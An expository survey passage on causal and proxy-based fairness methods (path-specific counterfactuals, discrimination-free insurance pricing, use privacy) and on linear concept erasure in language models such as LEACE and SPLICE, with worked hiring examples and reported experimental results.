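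Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that such methods discard too much information. An address carries information about race, but it may also show how long the applicant's commute would be. Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over the variables on unfair routes, which loses what they reveal about the individual. In Chiappa and Gillam's linear example, the constraint from Kilbertus and colleagues cancels the affected variable completely. Chiappa and Gillam's method keeps the variable and corrects it to the value it would have had if the person were in a baseline group. With A = 0 as the baseline, R becomes R − A and the direct term disappears, while Q stays the same. If the address influenced another variable, the correction would carry through to it. For nonlinear systems, they estimate the noise terms with a neural network.

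The table applies each rule to the applicant with U_Q = 1 and U_R = 2.

| Scoring rule | Score if A = 1 | Score if A = 0 | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 3Q + 4R + 5A | 26 | 11 | 15 |
| Delete A: 3Q + 4R | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| Delete A and the address: 3Q | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Correct the address: 3Q + 4(R − A) | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Correct everything: 3(Q − 2A) + 4(R − A) | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Deleting the address and correcting it both leave 6 points, but only correcting it keeps the 8 points this applicant gets from the address for reasons unrelated to race.

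### Text with several related facts

A language model can produce many outcomes at once. Asked for a story about a fictional applicant, it may invent an education, a job and a salary, and the education may then influence the other two. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, extend the causal definitions to this case. For groups x₀ and x₁, an outcome Y and mediators W (the facts that come earlier in the causal order), they define

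DE = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀] − E[Y(x₀) | x₀]
IE = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀] − E[Y(x₁) | x₀]
SE = E[Y(x₁) | x₀] − E[Y(x₁) | x₁]

The direct and indirect effects work much as before. The spurious effect, SE, comes from background differences between the groups that the attribute does not cause, such as the women in a survey being older than the men. The observed gap between the groups equals DE − IE − SE. We subtract IE and SE because they measure the change from x₁ back to x₀. In the hiring example, the gap is 5 − (−10) − 0 = 15.

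Their method runs outside the language model. The user chooses which effects to remove and names any variables that may legitimately carry an effect, such as education. A program fits a statistical model to survey data, adjusts it to remove the chosen effects and draws one fictional person from the result. The language model then has to write its story around that person's education, job and salary.

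Okanović and colleagues tried this with four open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using three US surveys and one synthetic population. The outcomes included low salary, diabetes and marijuana use. Removing the direct, indirect and spurious effects together reduced the average gap in the final outcome from 6.56 to 0.54 percentage points. When they targeted one effect at a time, the direct effect fell from 6.82 to 1.32 points, the indirect effect from 2.62 to 0.97 and the spurious effect from 2.98 to 0.08.

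Keeping a permitted route was harder to verify. In the synthetic population, sex affected salary partly through education, which the test allowed, and partly through employment alone, which it did not. Removing every forbidden effect reduced the salary gap from 9.27 to 4.15 points, which is plausible if the education route remained. But when the method targeted only the indirect effect, that effect rose from 6.96 to 7.26 points, although it should have fallen because part of it ran through employment alone. The measurement combines permitted and forbidden indirect routes, so it cannot show whether the method separated them.

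The near-disappearance of the gap is also little evidence about the language models themselves, because a program chose the salaries and the models only wrote them down. They did so faithfully, since another model that read the stories recovered the assigned facts in 98.7% to 99.99% of cases. The method therefore works on models whose weights are secret, but a model that had to choose the salary itself would be as biased as before.

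### Who decides that a route is fair

None of these definitions determines which labels are right. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, leave the choice to an expert on the case. Okanović and colleagues leave it to the user, and think the user should also consider the groups affected. In the survey's hiring example, education is a fair mediator and having a mechanical hobby is a proxy for gender, but an employer hiring someone to repair machines might reasonably consider the hobby a fair mediator too.

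Expertise of this kind can establish whether a qualification predicts good work, but not whether an employer may rely on it when some applicants lack it because their schools were worse. Kusner and colleagues describe a lender whose applicants are sometimes denied jobs because employers are prejudiced. Unemployment does make default more likely, so even a perfect forecast of default would carry the employers' prejudice into the loan decision. Kusner and colleagues would base the decision only on things the protected attribute did not cause. One objection is that a lender who ignores unemployment will make loans that people cannot repay, which also hurts the borrowers.

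In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 34% of the women. Rates within departments were about the same, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam take the more permissive view that the effect of gender through choice of department is not unfair. Someone who believed that schools had steered girls away from certain subjects could call the same route unfair, and the admissions data would be consistent with either view.

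In US employment law, the corresponding idea is business necessity. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disproportionately harms one group can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. The plaintiff first had to show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, but the plaintiff could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines based on this doctrine are unconstitutional and that employers should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful. By October, the agency responsible for the guidelines had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them,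 according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that a disparate-impact case was heading to the Supreme Court. The Justice Department's opinion does not repeal the underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which also bars employers from adjusting employment-test scores by race or sex. That bar may rule out a correction like −10A. The EU's equality directives call the equivalent concept indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary, which is much harder to show than helpfulness.

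An edit that removes every effect of race would also remove the 6 points, even if no one had decided they were unfair. A developer who wants to keep them needs a more selective edit.

### When the graph is a guess

These calculations depend on a causal graph, and data alone may not be enough to identify the right one. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this for unresolved discrimination with two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, the attribute A influences a feature X₁, which influences the outcome, and the best predictor uses X₁. In the second, A influences the outcome, the outcome influences a feature X₂, and the best predictor adds A to X₂. The data have the same distribution in both scenarios, and because X₁ = A + X₂, the two predictors always give the same number. If X₁ is a resolving variable, such as a qualification, the predictor that uses it is acceptable, but the one that adds A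 directly is not. No statistical test on the data could determine which scenario produced them.

Counterfactuals need even stronger assumptions. Kusner and colleagues concede that data cannot in general refute their equations, even with experiments on every variable. They advise treating the graph as provisional and, where several graphs are plausible, looking for a predictor that is approximately fair under all of them. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the more basic problem that someone first has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. An applicant "of another race" might have the same résumé under a different name, or might have had a different childhood. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by intervening on proxies such as names, which an experimenter can change,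 unlike a person's race.

Data cannot determine some effects even when the graph is known. Suppose schooling affects the score directly, which is allowed, and also indirectly, by determining where people can afford to live, which is forbidden. To isolate the forbidden route, the score would have to respond to the schooling a person would have had in one group, while their address responded to the schooling they would have had in the other, but nobody ever has both. Pearl shows that an effect of this kind cannot be determined from data even when there are no hidden common causes.

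Hidden common causes create the same problem for simpler effects. Chiappa and Gillam suggest fitting a model with hidden variables by maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable. In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) object that two models can fit the data equally well and still imply very different effects, so comparing their likelihoods cannot show which is right. They instead compute the range of effects consistent with the data. If a cause and its effect each have two values, a person's outcome can depend on the cause in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as the cause, or the opposite. The data limit how many people of each type there can be, and an optimiser finds the smallest and largest effects within those limits. Narrowing the range would require more assumptions, but the range may still include zero, and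 the method assumes that the graph is correct.

A developer with access to the hiring system can measure part of the graph directly. They can find the weight of 4 by changing the address on a résumé and holding everything else fixed, and can find the 3 and the 5 with similar experiments. The remaining numbers, the 2 in Q = 2A + U_Q and the 1 in R = A + U_R, are facts about society, so they can't be measured from the system's internals. The developer can therefore set the direct and address weights to zero without a theory of why qualifications or addresses differ between groups, but needs such a theory to subtract 2A from someone's qualifications.

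## Why removing knowledge of an attribute can strengthen its proxies

Most models learn their weights from past decisions. If those decisions were biased and the training data omit race, a model can reproduce much of the bias by giving more weight to variables that correlate with race. Deleting race from a finished scoring formula does not strengthen these proxies, because the other weights stay the same.

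### How a proxy picks up the weight

Suppose past hiring scores included an unfair bonus of 5 points for applicants with A = 1, who make up half of all applicants. Ignoring qualifications, the past score is Y = 5A. The address number R equals A plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. Unlike in the earlier hiring system, R had no direct effect on past scores.

The developer now fits a linear model to these scores without A. The weight on R is its covariance with the score divided by its own variance. Since A has a variance of 0.25,

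weight on R = Cov(R, Y) / Var(R) = (5 × 0.25) / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2.5.

R is 1 unit higher on average in the favoured group, so the new model gives that group 2.5 of the 5 points, even though recruiters never rewarded applicants for their address.

If the developer includes A, the model gives A a weight of 5 and R a weight of zero, because R adds no further information about the score. The developer can then replace every applicant's A with the average, 0.5, so that everyone receives the same 2.5 points from A and the gap disappears.

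| Scores | Weight on A | Weight on R | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past scores | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Model fitted without A | none | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Model fitted with A, then A set to 0.5 for everyone | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Omitting A does more harm when there are more clues to it. With k clues like R, each with its own independent noise, a linear model fitted without A passes on 5k/(k + 1) points, which is 4 points with four clues and 4.5 with nine. A résumé contains many clues, such as hobbies and wording, so a model could recover most of the bonus even if no single clue reliably reveals the group.

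### Fitting with the attribute, then averaging it out

At least two papers develop the remedy in the last row of the table. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that removes proxy effects but loses less accuracy than banning every suspicious variable. They illustrated it with data from a US system that profiles unemployed workers. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, describe that method as essentially the same as theirs, and give a general formula and a justification for it.

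Let X be the features an insurer may use, A the protected attribute and Y the cost of a customer's claims. Write μ(x, a) for the expected cost of customers with features x and attribute a. An insurer that simply omits A from its data ends up charging

μ(x) = Σₐ μ(x, a) P(A = a | X = x).

The discrimination-free price is

h(x) = Σₐ μ(x, a) P*(a).

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the groups. The first weights each group by the probability that the customer belongs to it, given their features, so customers who resemble an expensive group pay more. The second uses the same weights for everyone, usually each group's share of all customers. The insurer needs the attribute to estimate μ, but not to price an individual customer.

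Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with invented health insurance data in which 133 of 157 smokers are women, and women file claims more often than men with the same smoking habits.

| Claims per customer | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.241 | 0.214 |
| Men | 0.167 | 0.159 |
| Price that omits gender | 0.229 | 0.176 |
| Discrimination-free price | 0.200 | 0.184 |

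If the price omits gender, smokers pay extra because they are probably women. If most smokers were men, smoking would instead be a sign of belonging to the cheaper group, and the price would understate the risk from smoking itself.

The formula needs data on every combination of features and groups. No men attend a girls' college, for example, so there is no data on what a male graduate of one would cost to insure, and the insurer has to drop that feature or extrapolate. The new prices may also fail to cover all the claims. In the smoking example, they cover 110.77 claims out of 112, and Lindholm and colleagues correct the shortfall by raising the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3%.

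Interpreting h(x) causally requires further assumptions. If A may influence X, both influence Y, and no hidden factor affects both X and Y, then h(x) is the expected cost under the intervention do(X = x). Without these assumptions, the formula still prevents X from acting as a proxy for A, but h(x) may not measure the effect of X on Y.

Even when the assumptions hold, the method leaves some routes from the attribute to the score. Applied to the earlier hiring system, S = 3Q + 4R + 5A, it would produce 3Q + 4R + 2.5, and a gap of 10 points would remain. It keeps the 4 points that come through the address because past recruiters rewarded addresses, whether or not they should have. Someone still has to decide which features belong in X. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) mentions later actuarial work that separates the routes with path-specific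 counterfactual fairness. The method also does not guarantee equal results for groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), by Lindholm and colleagues, gives an example in which the natural price satisfies none of the three most popular criteria of group fairness.

Critics usually object that the insurer has to collect the very information it must not use. Lindholm and colleagues concede that customers may find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive and answer them untruthfully. In the 5-point example, if the recorded A is wrong for a random 10% of applicants, the fitted model gives R a weight of about 1.3, and more than half of the 2.5-point gap remains after averaging out the recorded A. Collecting the data could also be challenged legally. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz,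 2020) nevertheless lists mandatory collection among its possible legal remedies, along with a duty to use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables.

A recruiter could imitate the method with a language model by scoring each résumé under names from every group and averaging the results, so that the applicant's own name makes no difference. But the language model was not trained with race or gender as a separate input, so its response to hobbies or addresses may already include some of the effect of those attributes, and averaging over names would not remove that.

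### Restricting use instead of possession

An insurer that follows this method has sensitive information but must follow a rule about how to use it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, call such rules use privacy. One of their examples is the US retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for using shopping histories to predict which customers were pregnant and market baby products to them. A company with detailed purchase records will always be able to make such predictions. Datta and colleagues therefore require its systems to "simulate ignorance", either by not inferring pregnancy or by not letting the inference affect decisions (encoding without use).

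A program has proxy use if one of its intermediate calculations is both closely associated with the protected fact and able to change the output. For a calculation with result X and a protected fact Z, the strength of association is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if X and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent. Requiring prediction in both directions keeps the definition from covering too much. A full shopping history may reveal a pregnancy, but pregnancy doesn't determine the history, so using the history for something unrelated is not proxy use.

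Influence is the chance that a person's outcome changes when their result from the calculation is replaced with that of another person chosen at random. This is similar to activation patching, but it replaces the result of a line of code instead of an activation. The auditor sets a minimum association, ε, and a minimum influence, δ.

Outcomes alone can hide proxy use. Suppose a retailer shows advertisements for baby products to customers whose purchases indicate pregnancy, and also to customers who are not pregnant and never look at advertisements. It can choose the numbers so that pregnant customers are no more likely than others to be shown the advertisement. A step in the program still identifies the pregnant customers and determines what they see. Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once:

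- A program that relies on the attribute as an input has proxy use.
- Replacing that input with a perfect predictor of it makes no difference to the verdict.
- Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference either.
- A program whose inputs are independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

The conflict arises because a predictor of the attribute can cancel out inside the combined function and leave no trace in the program's behaviour. The detection algorithm therefore examines the code, calculating each sub-expression's association with the attribute and influence on the output, and reports those that exceed both minimums. A person then judges whether each use is acceptable, since income may be associated with health and still be relevant to a loan. If the use is unacceptable, a repair algorithm replaces an expression in that part of the program, choosing the change that reduces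 accuracy least. In a simulated financial service, the method found more proxy uses than a baseline that deleted features associated with the attribute.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the definition to linear regression, where the term 2.5R in the example above would be a natural candidate for a proxy. The algorithm provably finds every proxy use in programs such as decision trees, which have a finite list of expressions. A transformer language model is much harder to search because any direction in any activation could be the intermediate calculation, and an auditor can't check them all.

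### How much one feature reveals

Lenders usually delete a feature once they identify it as a proxy, which sacrifices whatever else it predicts. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, offers a way to measure the problem and an alternative to deletion. The framework concerns proxy capacity, the extent to which a feature reveals membership of a group. The test divides the feature's values into regions R, finds the region with the highest share of group members and flags the feature if

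max P(Z = 1 | X ∈ R) ≥ T.

Taking the maximum catches cases that averages miss. In one synthetic feature, group members were concentrated in a narrow range of values. They made up 91% of the people in that range, but the feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02.

The threshold depends on the size of the group. If T were always 95%, a feature value would have to be 19 times as common among members as among others to flag a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 times as common for a group that makes up 3%. Sharma instead fixes this ratio, B, and calculates

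T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the population. With B = 19 and π = 0.2, the threshold is 82.6%.

To keep a flagged feature, the lender trains a function that computes a correction from each person's other features and adds it to the original value. Training reduces the highest group share while keeping the corrections small. The lender needs group labels only during training. Sharma tried this on Californian census data, with a model predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. People whose race was recorded as "some other race" made up 11.7% of the data but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the model's AUROC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version cut the highest group share to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added.

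These results don't show that the income model relied less on race, because the test measures what a feature encodes, whether or not the model uses it. The test also examines one feature at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass and still reveal the group when combined. A flexible enough model could learn to subtract the correction and recover the original feature, since it receives both the adjusted feature and the other features that determine the correction. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

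### When a model reads "black" as a colour

In the regression example, bias survives because a proxy takes over the missing attribute's weight. In language models, the problem may instead be that training against bias only takes effect when the model recognises that race is involved. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligned but Blind* with two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, a base version trained only to predict text and an aligned version trained further to be helpful and safe.

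The study's 9,232 prompts come in two matched forms. In the explicit form, the model says how far it agrees that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit form, the model pairs the words itself. Other prompts use guilty and innocent phrases or negative and positive traits. An unbiased model would agree with about 0% of the explicit statements. If it paired words at random, it would link black with the negative word in about 50% of the implicit prompts.

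| Prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit, with a prefix indicating colour | | 93.6% |
| Implicit, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | | 38.5% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much stronger. To find out why, Sun and colleagues studied the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from implicit prompts into a new prompt that asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Their score was the average rise in the probability of "color" minus the average rise in the probability of "race", so positive scores meant the model leaned towards colour. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt was plainly about colours (0.189), while the base model leaned slightly towards race, at −0.022. With names, the aligned model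 scored −0.345, so it could still represent race when the cue was clear. Sun and colleagues suggest that representing race triggers the behaviour the model learned in safety training, and that the ambiguous words don't trigger it.

If so, restoring awareness of race should reduce the bias. Inserting activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts reduced biased pairings in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. The association with weapons fell most, from 90% to 57.5%. The insertion worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18 of 32.

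They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial. This reduced biased pairings to 42.4%. When they fine-tuned only the first 20 layers, explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on a separate question-answering test fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. Fine-tuning all the layers lowered explicit bias further, to 0.5%, but the model gave no answer in 16.8% of cases, up from 0.7%.

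The activation experiment is better evidence for the explanation than the fine-tuning, because it changed only how the model represented two words. The fine-tuning examples also described racial disparities, such as unequal enforcement of workplace policies, so they taught the model more than what the words refer to. Another weakness is that the evidence about the cause comes from the 8B model, which was still heavily biased on explicit prompts before any intervention and so did not show the 70B model's contrast between low explicit and high implicit bias.

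Word pairings may also reveal little about real decisions. English often uses black for bad things and white for good ones, and the aligned model's score barely changed when the prompt indicated colour, so the model may have been repeating colour symbolism. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but a biased association by that standard doesn't show that the model would reject a Black applicant. A résumé usually gives a name instead of the word "black", and with names the pairings leaned slightly the other way. The study supports the narrower concern that an edit that hides race from a model might also disable safeguards that depend on recognising it. Testing that would require making the edit and then measuring actual hiring decisions.

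### Hiding names from a trained model

Recruiters can already hide applicants' names. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) measured how names affect the scores that models give applicants. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and made versions of each with 12 men's and 12 women's names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the applicants from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare. With all else equal, applicants with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard names and gender reduced this gap by only 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant.

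Next, a privacy filter replaced each name with a placeholder. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so this analysis covers only the other four models. The advantage for women was 0.139 points with names visible, and hiding the names removed 0.135 points of it.

This shows that the name carried the gender signal in these pairs, but we learn little more from the size of the reduction. Once the filter removed the names, the two versions of each résumé were identical, so any remaining gap had to be noise, as Hoffstedde and colleagues point out. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models inferred gender from the rest of the résumé and used that instead.

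They might, even though hiding a name from a trained model doesn't change its weights, so R can't gain weight as it did in the regression. A language model learns to predict from incomplete text, and the best prediction without a name is given by the formula for μ(x) above, which weights each group by its probability given the remaining clues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that hobbies and volunteering were enough for models to identify gender in nameless résumés. Testing whether hiding names makes such clues matter more would require varying the hobbies as well and comparing their effect on the score with and without the name.

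## How concept erasure works and what it guarantees

Concept erasure edits the model's activations, where clues from the name, the hobbies and the wording have already been combined. Hiding the name would leave the other clues in the text. A small numerical example from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) helps compare the methods. Applied to hiring, the example has four equally common kinds of applicant and an activation of two numbers. The first number, x₁, is 1 for experienced applicants and −1 for beginners. The second is x₂ = x₁ + z, where z is 1 for men and −1 for women. Gender has no connection with experience.

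### From repeated projection to a formula

INLP, the loop from the amnesic probing experiments, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. In the example, x₂ − x₁ equals z, so the first classifier uses the direction (−1, 1). Removing it moves every applicant onto the diagonal, where both numbers are equal. They are now 1.5 or −0.5 for the men and 0.5 or −1.5 for the women. The men's average is still higher, so a second classifier can do better than chance, and INLP removes the diagonal too, which erases all remaining information, including experience.

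INLP is similarly wasteful on real activations. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase part-of-speech information from BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance.

R-LACE, a method from 2022, replaces the loop by training a projection and a linear classifier against each other. The projection removes a fixed number of directions, and the classifier is trained to predict the concept from what remains. In the example, the best projection removes the direction (0, 1), which sets x₂ to zero and leaves experience intact. R-LACE almost completely erased gender from BERT's activations with a small edit. However, it searches for the projection by gradual training, whereas LEACE calculates its edit directly. The search took about 100 times as long as LEACE and does not guarantee an exact result.

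### Why equal averages are enough

The calculation is possible because linear guardedness is equivalent to a simple condition: every group has the same average activation. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations of men and women, and p the share of men. A linear predictor gives each person the score b + w·x, and a loss function L penalises wrong scores. If L is convex (it curves upwards, as squared error does), replacing everyone's score with their group's average cannot increase the average loss. Therefore

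average loss ≥ p·L(b + w·m₁, man) + (1 − p)·L(b + w·m₀, woman).

If m₁ and m₀ are equal, the right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the same score, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess.

For the other direction, suppose the averages differ. Start from the best constant guess, which gives everyone a probability p of being a man, and change the weights w slightly from zero. Under the loss used in logistic regression, the slope of the average loss is

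−p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

This is not zero, so moving w towards m₁ − m₀ gives a predictor with a lower loss than the constant guess. The expression p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) is also the covariance between the activation and gender (coded as 1 for men and 0 for women), so an eraser only has to make that covariance zero.

After such an edit, every linear score has the same average for men and women. Applying the edit to the three inputs of the earlier hiring system, S = 3Q + 4R + 5A, would remove the whole 15-point gap, including the 6 points due to differences in qualifications.

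### Whitening, projecting and restoring

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, W is a whitening matrix (the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix), W⁺ reverses the whitening, and P is a projection. The formula works in three steps.

1. Whitening subtracts μ and multiplies by W. The activations now vary equally in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
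2. P picks out each whitened activation's component along the gap between the group averages.
3. W⁺ converts that component back to the original scale, and LEACE subtracts it from x.

The table follows the four applicants, with whitened values multiplied by √5 to avoid fractions.

| Applicant | Activation | Whitened | Without the gap component | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced man | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
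| Experienced woman | (1, 0) | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Male beginner | (−1, 0) | (−3, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Female beginner | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Whitening turns the four points into a square. On the table's scale, the men's average is (−1, 2) and the women's is (1, −2). Removing the direction between these averages puts men and women with the same experience at the same point. The final activation is (x₁, x₁). Setting x₂ to zero would also erase gender, but it would move the activations by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE moves them less because it replaces x₂ with the value predicted from experience instead of with zero.

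LEACE removes one dimension to erase an attribute with two labels. To erase part of speech, which had 18 labels, from BERT's representations, it removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

### Erasing at every layer

Erasing an attribute at one layer may not last, because later layers can rebuild it from other tokens. Small edits make it practical to erase the attribute at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer's input, apply it, run the layer on the edited activations, and repeat this for each later layer. They fit the erasers in this order because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited model might miss some of the signal.

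They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models. The table gives the prediction loss for three of them, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier method that removes the same covariance but ignores correlations between features.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE at every layer | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
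| SAL at every layer | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on part of speech. That is probably right, since removing random directions did almost no harm, but the figures may overstate how heavily. The scrubbed Pythia 12B predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would, and a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that. Belrose and colleagues did not scrub a narrower concept, such as gender.

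One experiment erased gender only at the last layer of BERT, using Bias in Bios, a dataset of short web biographies labelled with each person's gender and one of 28 professions. A classifier predicted profession correctly 79.3% of the time before the erasure and 77.3% after it. The typical gap between how often it correctly identified the profession of women and of men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

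Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. LEACE equalises the average activations for all men and all women, but activations for male and female nurses may still differ, and a refitted classifier can learn from that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this conditional leakage and proposes TC-LEACE, a variant that erases the attribute within each task label.

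### What the guarantee leaves out

Equal average scores do not ensure equal decisions. Suppose three women score −1, −1 and 2, and three men score 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but an employer who selects everyone with a positive score would interview one woman and two men.

Several scores together can reveal even more. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes activations that form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. If men are in the top right and bottom left, women are in the other two, and the clusters are the same size and equally far from the centre, then both groups average zero and gender is linearly guarded. A classifier could assign applicants to four jobs by giving each job a linear score and choosing the highest. Each score would have the same average for men and women, but the chosen job would still identify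 the applicant's quadrant and therefore their gender.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the groups occupy regions separated by straight boundaries, however many regions there are. A language model chooses each token using thousands of linear scores, so its choice of words could reveal an attribute that LEACE has erased from the last layer. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier with only two outputs cannot leak the attribute, assuming that no linear predictor with a cutoff can beat guessing. This assumption is stricter than equal averages, as the example of the six applicants shows.

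A nonlinear probe can often recover the erased attribute. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) erased gender, sycophancy and safety labels from the activations of 13 language models. After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the erased label, on average, about 19 percentage points better than guessing. The remaining layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use the same signal. Concept scrubbing does not rule this out, because each layer can use a nonlinear signal before the next edit.

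The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser, as He and colleagues point out. On new résumés, the two averages will differ slightly by chance, and they may differ more if the applicants come from a different occupation or country.

### Keeping the task signal

Erasing an attribute also weakens signals that correlate with it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to prevent this with SPLICE, which adds a second condition to LEACE. If y is the task label, the edit M has to satisfy

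M·Cov(x, z) = 0 and M·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

SPLICE is the smallest edit that meets both conditions. In the four-applicant example, suppose experience and being a man raised past salaries equally, so that y = x₁ + z. The original activation has a covariance of (1, 2) with salary. LEACE reduces this to (1, 1). SPLICE restores it to (1, 2) by producing (x₁, 2x₁), which keeps nothing about gender and doubles the experience signal in the second coordinate.

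A linear classifier could do that doubling itself. Holstege and colleagues prove that LEACE and SPLICE lead to identical predictions if someone refits a linear classifier without penalising large weights. The choice between the two methods matters when the rest of the model stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model.

They tested this on the last layer of three Llama models, using unfinished sentences about people in various professions. They aimed to erase how strongly stereotypes associate a profession with men, while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect.

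| Model | Stereotype, no edit | Stereotype, LEACE | Stereotype, SPLICE | Fact, no edit | Fact, LEACE | Fact, SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the factual signal. In the two Llama 2 models, though, SPLICE made factual gender more influential than it was before the edit, much as it doubled experience in the example.

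SPLICE comes closer than any other linear eraser to removing a harmful use of gender while keeping a legitimate one. It works because the researchers could score stereotype and fact separately for each profession. A résumé has no separate label for "gender as it affects the salary", so a developer would have to erase gender itself. SPLICE also sometimes fails in the middle layers, where a developer might most want to intervene.

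### Erasing what nonlinear probes can read

Stronger erasers try to make the edited activation independent of the attribute, so that no probe of any kind can recover it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information can survive. Let X be the original activation, A the attribute and Z the edited activation. Since the eraser sees only X,

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A),

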